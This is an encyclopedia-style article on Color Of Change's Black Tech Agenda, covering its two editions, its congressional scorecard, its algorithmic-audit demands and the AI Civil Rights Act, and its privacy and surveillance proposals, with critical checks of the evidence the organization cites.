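# Color Of Change's Black Tech Agenda and its technology policy platform

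## Color Of Change and the two editions of its agenda

The Black Tech Agenda is the technology policy platform of Color Of Change, a US racial justice organization. It covers discrimination by software, personal data and surveillance, monopoly power, internet access and online disinformation. Color Of Change published the first edition, a 15-page document addressed to Congress, on 13 September 2022. In the 49-page second edition, published at the end of 2024, it extended the platform to artificial intelligence and included demands on state governments and companies as well as on Congress.

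### The organization

Van Jones and James Rucker founded Color Of Change in 2005 to publicize what they saw as President George W. Bush's neglect of African Americans, according to InfluenceWatch's *Color of Change*, a profile on a site run by a conservative group. Color Of Change is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely, and has a charitable sister organization, the Color Of Change Education Fund. It claims about seven million members, but membership is loosely defined. People who signed the online petition for the 2022 agenda, Color Of Change's *I Support the Black Tech Agenda*, also signed up for its emails.

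Those emails ask members to act, often against a company. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in autumn 2022, members sent more than 10,000 emails and made over 800 calls urging Coca-Cola, Disney and other advertisers to leave the platform. More than a dozen large companies suspended their advertising. *Amid Twitter Chaos, COC’s Black Tech Agenda and Scorecard Launch*, published by Color Of Change, credits their pressure, though Musk's mass firings alone gave advertisers a reason to leave. The organization also lobbies in person. Color Of Change (2025) reported that its members visited more than 100 congressional offices in 2025 over the federal budget. A Color Of Change staff email describes pressing the Black Tech Agenda on elected officials at the Congressional Black Caucus's annual conference.

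Rashad Robinson was president when the first edition appeared. According to InfluenceWatch, the organization's revenue fell from $19.1 million in 2021 to $4.0 million in 2023, when it spent $11.6 million. It laid off staff in three rounds in 2023. *Nonprofit's Layoffs Were Illegal, NLRB Judge Says* (Banks, 2024) reports that in September 2024 a judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for disputes between employers and unions, ruled the layoffs illegal because management had not first negotiated with the staff union. Robinson resigned within weeks of the ruling, and Wikipedia cites a headline of 16 October 2024 from the news outlet Prism that links the two events. Portia Allen-Kyle, the interim executive director, signed the foreword to the second edition. Nadine Smith, who had led the civil rights group Equality Florida, took over in January 2026, and Color Of Change's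 *Meet our team* lists Smith as president and chief executive.

### The 2022 agenda

Color Of Change's *The Black Tech Agenda* has six policy areas, which the organization calls pillars: antitrust and small business, privacy, algorithmic accountability, broadband access, net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally), and disinformation and misinformation. Each section has a paragraph explaining why the issue affects Black communities and a sentence beginning "Congress must" that states the main demand. It then gives a short, footnoted list of harms, a list of what a good law would contain, and a box headed "When we win" with the expected results. As is typical of a campaign document, most of the sources cited are press articles (20 of 23).

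The most distinctive part of the template is a pair of boxes contrasting a "fake solution" with a "real solution". On privacy, the fake solution is to make users protect themselves by opting out of data collection, and the real one is to ban harmful practices. On algorithmic accountability, the fake solution is to let companies regulate themselves, and the real one is independent audits, in which someone other than the company that builds or uses a system tests it for bias or other harm. In the launch release, Robinson explained the device by accusing Silicon Valley of having a policy agenda "full of fake solutions to real problems" (Color Of Change, 2022).

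The contrast between real and fake solutions works best where somebody actually holds the position in the "fake" box. People do defend opt-outs and self-regulation, so a reader learns something from seeing them rejected. The antitrust pillar is weaker because its fake solution is to "lock existing companies in place" and let them dominate unfairly, which no opponent would recognize as their own view. In the broadband pillar, the real solution is a goal, high-quality, affordable internet for everyone, and the means of reaching it are in the policy list on the next page. Color Of Change doesn't attribute any of the fake solutions to a particular lawmaker or bill, so the boxes are of little use for judging legislation.

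Four Democrats endorsed the agenda at its launch: Senators Cory Booker of New Jersey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, and Representatives Robin Kelly of Illinois and Pramila Jayapal of Washington. Color Of Change wrote the document, and each lawmaker provided a supporting quotation. In these quotations, none committed to a particular bill. Kelly praised the agenda partly for strengthening cybersecurity, but the 2022 edition makes no demands on that subject. The endorsements are better read as support for the agenda's general direction than for every item in it.

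### The scorecard

Two months later, on 17 November 2022, Color Of Change published a scorecard rating 148 members of Congress on the six pillars. The members came from four committees with power over technology bills: House Energy and Commerce; House Judiciary; Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation; and Senate Judiciary. Each member received full, partial or no credit on each pillar. The ratings drew on members' survey answers, sponsorship of bills and public support for key legislation (Color Of Change, 2022). The MacArthur Foundation, which funds the organization, described the scorecard as a way for constituents to hold their representatives accountable.

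The top score was 6, so full credit on a pillar is presumably worth one point. The release gives no value for partial credit. A hypothetical House member might earn full credit on algorithmic discrimination, broadband and net neutrality, partial credit on privacy and disinformation, and none on antitrust. If partial credit is worth half a point, the member's total is 3 + (2 × 0.5) + 0 = 4 out of 6. If it is worth a quarter of a point, the total is 3.5. A colleague with full credit on four pillars and none on privacy or disinformation would also score 4, although the two would vote quite differently on a privacy bill.

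Eight Democrats got the full 6, more than 40 Republicans failed, and four Democrats scored below 3. Color Of Change named five of the eight: Booker, Warren, Jayapal, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York. All five had already endorsed the agenda, which is unsurprising but means that most of the top scorers already agreed with the organization that scored them.

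The scorecard included Warren even though she sat on neither of the Senate committees it covered. In that Congress she served on the Armed Services, Banking, Finance and Aging committees. Color Of Change wrote in the release that the graded members belong to the covered committees, and it did not explain her inclusion. The most likely reasons are that she endorsed the agenda and sponsored a bill against anticompetitive mergers.

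The party gap also needs careful interpretation because six equally weighted pillars favor a lawmaker who agrees with the whole platform over one who fights hard for a single part of it. In 2022 three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Chuck Grassley and Lindsey Graham, joined Democrats in pressing for a vote on two antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group, recalled the episode in a letter to Chuck Schumer, who as Senate majority leader had declined to bring either bill to the floor. A Republican who backed only those bills from the list could earn at most one point out of six. Schumer sat on none of the four committees, although his decision mattered more than any of the scores.

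### Bills and the two-year clock

The 2022 document contains no bill titles. The launch release cites two bills, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 and the Prohibiting Anticompetitive Mergers Act, as groundwork for the agenda. The second edition cites many more. A citation does not always mean that Color Of Change formally supports the bill, since organizations often cite a bill as an example of the kind of law they want ("a bill such as") without endorsing it. A *named* bill is one that the agenda or its release cites. An *endorsed* bill has Color Of Change's formal support, as shown by the organization's own statement or the sponsor's list of endorsers. Some bills are both named and endorsed.

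The distinction matters because a bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. To try again, a sponsor must reintroduce it under a new number and gather cosponsors and committee votes from the beginning. The Congress in session when the scorecard came out ended less than seven weeks later, on 3 January 2023. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, one of the two antitrust bills that Schumer kept from the floor, expired then. In the second edition, Color Of Change asks Congress to "re-introduce and pass" it.

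In the same weeks, Congress did pass the Martha Wright-Reed Just and Reasonable Communications Act, which lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cap what prisoners' families pay for calls. A decade earlier, Color Of Change, with its members and partners, had pressured Securus, the largest prison phone company, into publicly supporting such legislation, according to an item in Benton Institute's *Color of Change*, a collection of documents on the organization. The bill was not part of the agenda, but its passage shows how long such a campaign can take to succeed.

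Markey and Clarke reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill against discriminatory algorithms, on 2 December 2025, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). The bill's deadline is 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends.

### The updated agenda

Nasser Eledroos, a policy strategist at Color Of Change, led the research and writing of the second edition, *Advancing Equity and Reimagining Technology*. The notes to *Black Tech Agenda to Empower Black Communities* (2025), an episode of the podcast Everyday Injustice in which Eledroos discussed the agenda, describe his role the same way. The second edition's acknowledgements list four backers: the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Open Society Action Fund and the Omidyar Network.

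The document has no release date but appears to have been released in the last weeks of 2024. Allen-Kyle signed the foreword as interim executive director, so it dates from after Robinson resigned in October. The press release, which AFRO carried, refers back to an election season "rife with disinformation", and on 7 January 2025 TheHub.news described the agenda as recently released. Color Of Change (2025) has since called it "Our 2024 Black Tech Agenda".

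Each of the six new pillars has four parts. "The Crisis" describes the harm, and "The Vision" describes the desired outcome. "The Path Forward" begins with public education, coalitions and local organizing, then lists demands on governments and companies, along with projects that communities can run themselves. "Know Your Opposition" covers who profits from the current system, how they resist change, and which "surface-level fixes" to distrust. The earlier edition's fake solutions reappear among these fixes in more detail, including carbon credits, voluntary audits without outside oversight, and retraining courses that lead to no job.

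| 2022 pillar | Place in the updated agenda |
|---|---|
| Broadband access | Clean digital access, together with data centers and electronic waste |
| Net neutrality | No demand of its own; appears among opponents' tactics |
| Privacy | Individual control over digital lives |
| Disinformation and misinformation | Individual control over digital lives |
| Algorithmic accountability | Mainly fair technology for Black economic success |
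| Antitrust and small business | Fair technology for Black economic success |
| None | Community control of neighborhood technology, including repair |
| Partly antitrust (non-compete clauses) | Protection and pathways for workers |
| None | Creators' control over their expression |

The 2022 document mentions artificial intelligence only in the title of an article cited in a footnote. The second edition discusses it under every pillar, with topics ranging from hiring software to imitations of singers. The audience has also changed. Color Of Change now presents state and city laws as models, including Illinois's biometric privacy act and Seattle's rules for gig workers, and asks members to press companies through consumer campaigns and shareholder activism.

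This breadth makes the second edition's priorities unclear. The first edition gave members of Congress six main demands, while the second has dozens, from a new federal agency to local recycling events, and doesn't rank them. Some also seem to conflict. Color Of Change warns against technology literacy programs that shift responsibility to users, then proposes teaching people to protect their own data. The two are compatible if the objection is to companies offering lessons in place of reform, which seems to be the intended meaning. By July 2025 the organization had a shorter list. In its response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it asked Congress for mandatory bias audits, community consent for technology infrastructure and real penalties for discriminatory AI.

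### Internet access, data centers and creative work

Both editions call for public investment in broadband and for community-owned networks. Color Of Change reports that 38 percent of Black residents of the rural South lack internet at home, compared with 23 percent of white residents. It also cites larger learning losses in mostly minority school districts during the pandemic, but all the districts compared were teaching remotely, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of lacking a connection. The updated agenda also calls for renewing the Affordable Connectivity Program, a federal subsidy for household internet bills that ran out of money in 2024 despite the organization's appeal to the Biden administration. On net neutrality, the 2022 edition called on Congress to classify internet service as a common carrier under the FCC. The commission restored net neutrality rules itself in 2024,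 but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, which left legislation as the main route.

The second edition adds data centers to the agenda. Color Of Change wants environmental impact studies before approval, civil rights reviews for federally funded projects, carbon-neutral energy for AI development and a say for residents over what gets built near them. Its main example is Memphis, where it blames X for running fossil fuel generators without permits in a polluted Black area, though the article it cites is about xAI, a different Musk company. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025, by contrast, made faster construction a priority. That December, the Kapor Foundation's *New Report Reveals How California’s Growing AI Infrastructure Threatens Environmental and Health* (2025) warned that the siting of data centers in California threatens to deepen existing inequities.

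The same concern for local control leads Color Of Change to support the right to repair, meaning access to the manuals, parts and tools needed to fix a device. It argues that a broken phone can cut a household off from the internet, since 21 percent of Black adults go online only through a smartphone, compared with 12 percent of white adults. It supports a Fair Repair Act at the state and federal levels. Prospects have been better in the states, and New York, Minnesota and California had all passed repair laws for electronics before the updated agenda appeared.

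For creators, Color Of Change wants AI developers to obtain consent before training on someone's work, individuals to be able to sue developers who don't, and a federal right of publicity to protect each person's likeness. It also wants Congress to confirm that only humans can hold copyright. This would largely restate current law, since a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act already requires a human author. A far more ambitious proposal would pay artists a royalty whenever AI-generated content used their likeness or style. Copyright protects particular works but leaves others free to imitate an artist's style, so a style royalty would need a new legal right. It would also need a way to decide whose style a given song contains, which the agenda does not provide. The likeness protection has a clearer path, because senators from both parties reintroduced the NO FAKES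 Act in April 2025. That bill would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and image.

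## Algorithmic discrimination: audits, civil rights law and the AI Civil Rights Act

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated decision system, software that makes or shapes decisions about people, causes worse treatment or outcomes for a legally protected group. Employers use such systems to screen applicants, lenders to approve loans and insurers to set premiums. Color Of Change's main remedy in both editions of the agenda is the independent audit. It has endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that would write much of this remedy into law. Since April 2025, however, the federal government has been withdrawing from the legal doctrine the bill relies on.

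### The demands

Under Color Of Change's 2022 agenda, an independent assessor regularly checks a company's algorithms for discrimination and privacy risks, and the results are public. A federal evaluator, whose staff includes experts on technology and civil rights, conducts and verifies these assessments. If an algorithm discriminates, the company suspends it, removes the problem and repairs the harm already done. Color Of Change doesn't specify how large a disparity counts as discrimination, or whether repair for a rejected job applicant means money, a fresh review or the job itself.

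The updated agenda adds rules to help people find out that software has judged them. Color Of Change wants real-time notice when someone is dealing with AI, and a visible sign when AI makes or supports a decision about hiring, lending, housing, health care, education or government benefits. Government agencies would list their AI systems in a public registry. Employers would have to document the criteria and data behind their systems, report how results differ by race, gender and age, submit to regular outside audits, and let workers challenge decisions that affect their jobs. These rules matter because a rejected applicant who never learns that software was involved has little reason to ask for an audit or call a lawyer. (For policing and sentencing, Color Of Change wants bans instead.)

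### Disparate impact and what an audit can show

Most of these demands depend on a doctrine called disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about diploma requirements and aptitude tests, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. The doctrine suits software because nobody has to prove that a programmer meant to discriminate. A system that never receives an applicant's race can still rely on details that correlate with it, such as ZIP code.

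Suppose a hiring tool passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to pass at least 48 Black applicants to meet that threshold.

The ratio is only the first step in the inquiry. The employer can still defend the tool by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even then, the applicants can win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller gap.

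The four-fifths rule is also crude because it ignores sample size. If 6 of 10 white applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.67, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 60 and 50 percent give a ratio of 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold even though the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An auditor with the right data could find the 0.70 ratio, break it down by race and sex together, and test whether a particular input, such as employment gaps, produces it. The auditor could not tell from pass rates alone whether the rejected applicants could have done the job, since the employer never hired them. Pass rates also leave out who decided not to apply and what recruiters did with the tool's recommendations.

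Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, which weakens the mandate because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or breaking the law.

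### The evidence for bias

Color Of Change has a good case that automated decisions can discriminate, but several of its examples don't support what it says about them. It writes that Amazon abandoned a hiring tool in 2018 after finding that it penalized applicants connected to women's colleges and to "minority groups". The Reuters article it cites reports bias against women but no finding about race, and reports that Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but the 2022 edition cites the same story for the claim that algorithms reject applicants for interviews.

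That edition also states as fact that algorithms give women lower credit limits than men with the same income. Its source is a 2019 article about an investigation into Apple's credit card. New York's financial regulator closed that investigation in March 2021, eighteen months before the agenda appeared, and found no unlawful discrimination.

According to the updated agenda, a 2019 report by The Markup, an investigative news outlet, found that big banks' algorithms denied Black people home loans more often than white people "with similar credit scores". The report came out in August 2021 and used data from 2019. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) explains the report's method, which could not account for credit scores because the government doesn't release them.

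The Markup analyzed about 2.4 million applications for conventional mortgages, using a regression with 17 variables, including income, debt-to-income ratio and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, to compare similar applicants. The odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for similar white applicants. If lenders denied 10 percent of white applicants, they would deny about 17 percent of comparable Black applicants, or 1.7 times the white rate.

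The Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit history, according to National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back*. Marketplace (2021) noted that regulators had found that credit scores alone don't account for racial disparities in lending. Both points can be true, because scores may explain much of a gap but not all of it.

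Later research with better data found a smaller effect. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential federal records that include credit scores. Observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials. The remaining gap was one to two percentage points, part of which reflected risks the researchers could not observe directly. This is strong evidence that lenders do not widely treat equally risky applicants differently, but it doesn't settle the question of disparate impact. A race-blind rule based on credit scores can carry earlier disadvantages into today's loan decisions, and the legal question is whether another rule would predict repayment equally well while doing less harm.

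The Markup's data recorded lenders' final decisions, so the data can't show how much of the gap in denials came from software and how much from staff. Color Of Change cites the investigation to support a claim that algorithms charge Black borrowers higher interest rates, but the analysis measured loan denials.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of algorithmic discrimination in hiring than the Amazon story. Five language models scored about 361,000 résumés on which the applicants' apparent race and sex had been randomly assigned, so differences in qualifications could not explain differences in scores. The models favored women and marked down Black men, enough to change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

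A conventional audit could miss effects this small. If a tool passed 60 percent of white men and 57 percent of equally qualified Black men, the ratio would be 0.95, far above the four-fifths threshold. An audit by race alone could miss even more, since higher scores for Black women would partly cancel lower scores for Black men. Detecting this bias requires experiments with matched résumés, which none of Color Of Change's demands specify.

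### The AI Civil Rights Act

Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office listed Color Of Change among the endorsers of the AI Civil Rights Act when Markey and Clarke reintroduced it in December 2025. The details below come from the September 2025 draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025).

The bill applies to "consequential actions", meaning decisions that materially affect a person's access to important opportunities and services, or the cost and terms of those opportunities and services. These include decisions about jobs, education, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, criminal justice, elections and government benefits. The bill also covers software that doesn't make the final decision, such as a program that ranks job candidates for a human manager.

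The AI Civil Rights Act would bar developers, who build or substantially modify an algorithm, and deployers, who use it commercially, from causing a disparate impact. If a system produced unequal results, the company would have to show that the practice behind them is necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. It would still lose if an alternative would serve that interest with less unequal results. This test closely follows existing employment law but would cover many more decisions and traits, including income level and limited English proficiency.

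Before releasing or using a system, a company must evaluate whether harm is plausible. If it decides harm is not plausible, it must send its written reasons to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. If harm is plausible, it must hire an independent auditor to examine the design, the training data, test results across demographic groups and possible alternatives. Deployers must repeat the evaluation every year and hire an auditor if they find that harm has occurred. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), which backs the bill, summarizes it as requiring independent audits, but the company first decides whether an audit is needed. New York's experience suggests that letting companies make this decision is a serious weakness, though the FTC can check their written reasons.

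The bill disqualifies auditors who helped build or use the system, work for the company in another role or hold a financial interest in it. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for audits of their financial accounts, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The federal evaluator in the 2022 agenda would avoid this problem, but the bill has no equivalent. It lets the FTC hire up to 500 people and creates a federal job category for algorithm auditors, but it does not require the agency to repeat or verify private audits.

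The bill's enforcement provisions are stronger than its audit trigger. The FTC could act against violators, and state attorneys general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of average annual revenue, whichever is greater. Individuals could also sue, alone or as a class, for the greater of $15,000 per violation or three times their losses. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep these cases out of court. The FTC would have two years to write rules on when people can appeal an automated decision to a human or opt out of one.

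The updated agenda names a different bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, as a model. It would direct the FTC to require impact assessments from larger companies, but it has no general ban on disparate impact. It would also let companies assess themselves, which falls short of the independence Color Of Change has demanded since 2022.

| 2022 demand | AI Civil Rights Act | Algorithmic Accountability Act |
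|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | Before use and every year | Before and after use, under FTC rules |
| Independent | Outside auditor if the company finds harm plausible or actual | Company assesses itself |
| Public | Summaries online and an FTC repository, minus trade secrets | Repository with limited information |
| Federal evaluator | FTC receives reports but need not verify them | FTC receives summary reports |
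| Suspension | Company must certify that harm is unlikely; courts can order a halt | Company must try to reduce serious harm |
| Repair | Damages for individuals | No individual right to sue |

The AI Civil Rights Act has not become law and has no Republican sponsor. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), lists the House version as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction. The U.S. Senate's version, *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

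### Software as a boss

Color Of Change is concerned with automated decisions about firing and pay as well as hiring. It writes that automated systems fired more than 300 workers at one Amazon warehouse in Baltimore in 2019, often without human review. The Verge article it cites covers dismissals between August 2017 and September 2018, and Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. The example still shows why a right to challenge a decision requires a person with the power to reverse it.

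The updated agenda names the No Robot Bosses Act, which would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems for employment decisions and require meaningful human oversight. The word "meaningful" matters because a manager who approves every recommendation in a few seconds adds little protection. The Senate version expired in January 2025, within weeks of the updated agenda's release, and its lead sponsor, Bob Casey, had just lost his seat.

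Color Of Change wants other places to copy Seattle's rules on "deactivation", when a platform such as Uber cuts off a worker's account. It highlights 14 days' notice, human review and an appeals process in the rules, which took effect in January 2025. For pay, the updated agenda points to Colorado's transparency law for gig work. The Fair Pay, Fair Price campaign also addresses pay transparency, as does the Empowering App-Based Workers Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 that would make platforms disclose more about how they set workers' pay. A driver who can't see how an algorithm sets fares has no practical way to check whether it pays some groups less.

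### Objections

Cost is the most practical objection to the AI Civil Rights Act. The bill has no exemption for small businesses, so a landlord with a few apartments who uses tenant-screening software could count as a deployer. The landlord could use the developer's evaluation, but would have to arrange a separate audit if harm is plausible, which it is for almost any screening tool. A size threshold, like the one in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would fix much of this but would leave some people unprotected.

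A deeper objection is that fairness has several definitions, and a system generally can't satisfy them all. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that when groups' underlying rates differ, a score can't both mean the same thing for every group and have equally large errors in each, except in special cases. The hiring example shows a related conflict. If exactly 60 of the white applicants and 42 of the Black applicants could do the job, a tool that made no mistakes would still produce the ratio of 0.70.

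Disparate impact law doesn't require equal pass rates, so an employer whose tool perfectly identified who could do the job could justify unequal results. In practice, though, nobody knows exactly who could do the job, and employers often train tools on past performance ratings, which may be biased. The bill leaves auditors and courts to judge whether a tool's results are justified, so companies would face uncertainty until court rulings or FTC rules clarified the standard.

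Opponents also argue that existing civil rights law already covers software, and to a large extent it does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California has let Derek Mobley, a job applicant, pursue discrimination claims against a company that supplies hiring software to employers. But Mobley sued after, by his account, more than 100 rejections, and most people don't collect that much evidence. Mandatory testing would find problems without depending on such a plaintiff. Color Of Change mostly attributes opposition to audits to profit and secrecy, and its agenda would be more persuasive if it addressed these objections directly.

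### The federal retreat and the fight over state laws

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate impact the lowest possible priority. The order's main argument is that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, then moved to close its pending disparate impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by recipients of federal money. The repeal undercut the updated agenda's demand that the department require those recipients to audit their AI systems for discrimination.

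The president can't repeal the 1991 employment law, and workers can still sue under it. But private lawsuits are a poor substitute for enforcement by an agency that can demand a company's data before anyone has proved a case. The retreat makes the bill's individual right to sue more valuable and casts more doubt on its reliance on the FTC.

Because states could fill part of the gap, preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has become important. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by a vote of 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. In December Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI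 laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In it, he singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and argued that such rules could force AI to give false results. An executive order can't by itself override a state law, so the threat depends on courts, funding conditions and Congress.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, published for comment before formal introduction. The draft would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

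Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objects that the draft contains nothing on algorithmic discrimination. But it describes the ban as covering state laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models, so a state rule on how employers use hiring software might survive, while a rule requiring developers to test their models for bias might not. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announces a letter from more than 130 groups opposing the draft. The announcement does not name Color Of Change among the signers.

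In July, part of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Outside audits have thus gained bipartisan support in Congress for the most powerful AI models rather than for everyday decisions about jobs and loans. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

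Congress has not yet passed a general preemption law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms but thinks the Democrats' gains could bring a federal standard. The value of that standard to Color Of Change would depend largely on whether it covered discrimination and allowed stronger state laws, as the AI Civil Rights Act would.

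## Data privacy, facial recognition and police surveillance

Color Of Change's privacy proposals would limit the data that companies and agencies collect, and would end collection for police facial recognition. Auditors, by contrast, look for unfair decisions after the data behind them has been collected. The United States still has no general federal privacy law, so people's rights over their data depend largely on the state they live in.

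### From flat bans to individual control

In the 2022 agenda, Color Of Change asked Congress for "bright-line rules", meaning flat bans on certain ways of collecting, using and transferring data, instead of a right to opt out. It also asked Congress to prohibit discriminatory uses of data and create an agency to enforce privacy rights. The agency would have the power to destroy illegally collected data and disable computer systems built with it.

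The power to disable systems matters because a facial recognition model keeps working after its developer erases the photos that trained it. The FTC has already won this remedy in individual cases. In 2021, for example, the photo app developer Everalbum agreed to delete models it had developed from users' photos.

Color Of Change specifically lists only one practice for a flat ban, biometric surveillance, which identifies or tracks people by their faces, voices or other physical traits. Some of its examples of harm may also be candidates for a ban, such as health apps that send data to Facebook and travel sites that raise prices when shoppers hesitate. It cites a 2010 newspaper column for the travel example. A lawmaker drafting the bill would still have to decide which uses of data to outlaw.

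Color Of Change's updated agenda emphasizes people's control over their own data. Companies would collect only the data they need, ask before sharing or selling it, and delete it on request. They could not charge people extra or remove features for protecting their data. A new agency modeled on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) would help people whose data is misused, but the updated text no longer includes the power to destroy data and disable systems.

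Requiring consent returns some of the burden to users. It is better than an opt-out because people who do nothing stay protected, and the limit on collection applies whatever users choose. But companies can keep asking until people agree, and people often agree without reading. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, said that he scrolls quickly through policies and automatically clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Consent also does little against discrimination, because a lender can misuse data that an applicant willingly provided. The updated agenda addresses that problem by calling for a general privacy law with civil rights protections "at its core".

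### Data brokers, platforms and biometric data

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who usually have no direct dealings with them. Since the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, police have generally needed a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company. They can avoid that requirement by buying similar data from a broker. Color Of Change wants Congress to reintroduce and pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would close this loophole.

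The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration objected that foreign governments could still buy Americans' data from brokers while American investigators could not. Congress weakened that objection the same month by barring brokers from selling sensitive data to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

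In March 2026, Senators Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, revived the proposal as part of a larger bill that Warren cosponsored, according to Utah Policy's *Lee introduces bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*. The heading of the relevant part of the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* describes a ban on purchases by federal law enforcement, so city police could presumably keep buying. The bill would also renew Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications abroad but also captures messages from Americans.

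Section 702 expired in June. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argued that the lapse gave Congress a chance to fix the loopholes without a deadline. But by November, Demand Progress' *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!* was warning that the administration was adding a renewal to the annual defense bill. It urged Congress to reject any version that left the data broker loophole open.

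The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in 2023, is the named bill that comes closest to creating the agency proposed in 2022. It would have created a commission to regulate online platforms, license the largest ones and revoke licenses for repeated, serious misconduct, but it expired in January 2025. The CFPB, the updated agenda's other model, shows how much such an agency depends on the president. The Trump administration halted most of the bureau's work in February 2025, and in May the bureau withdrew a proposed rule on data brokers.

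State laws have gone further. California's Delete Act, approved in 2023, lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker. The state opened the request system in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests in August. Color Of Change describes the law as a way to remove data from "corporate databases", which is too broad, because the law doesn't cover data that a store or social network collected directly from its own customers. The updated agenda calls for introducing a similar federal bill, although senators from both parties had already introduced one in 2022 and again in 2023.

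Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2024 the state limited damages to one award per person, after a court ruling had allowed a separate claim for every scan. The law exempts government agencies, so copying it nationwide would not restrict police.

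### Civil rights in the federal privacy bills

Color Of Change signed *Support a Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law that Safeguards Civil Rights Online*, a May 2022 letter from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights to congressional leaders. The signers wanted bias testing, regulation of data brokers, a right for individuals to sue and a ban on discriminatory uses of data.

That year's American Data Privacy and Protection Act contained all of these, and a House committee approved it 53 to 2. In August, 48 organizations urged a floor vote in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Speaker Pelosi Urging Vote* and accepted some preemption of state privacy laws as a compromise. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi worried that the bill would weaken California's protections, and it never reached the floor. Color Of Change did not sign the August letter, but that alone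 doesn't show that it opposed the bill.

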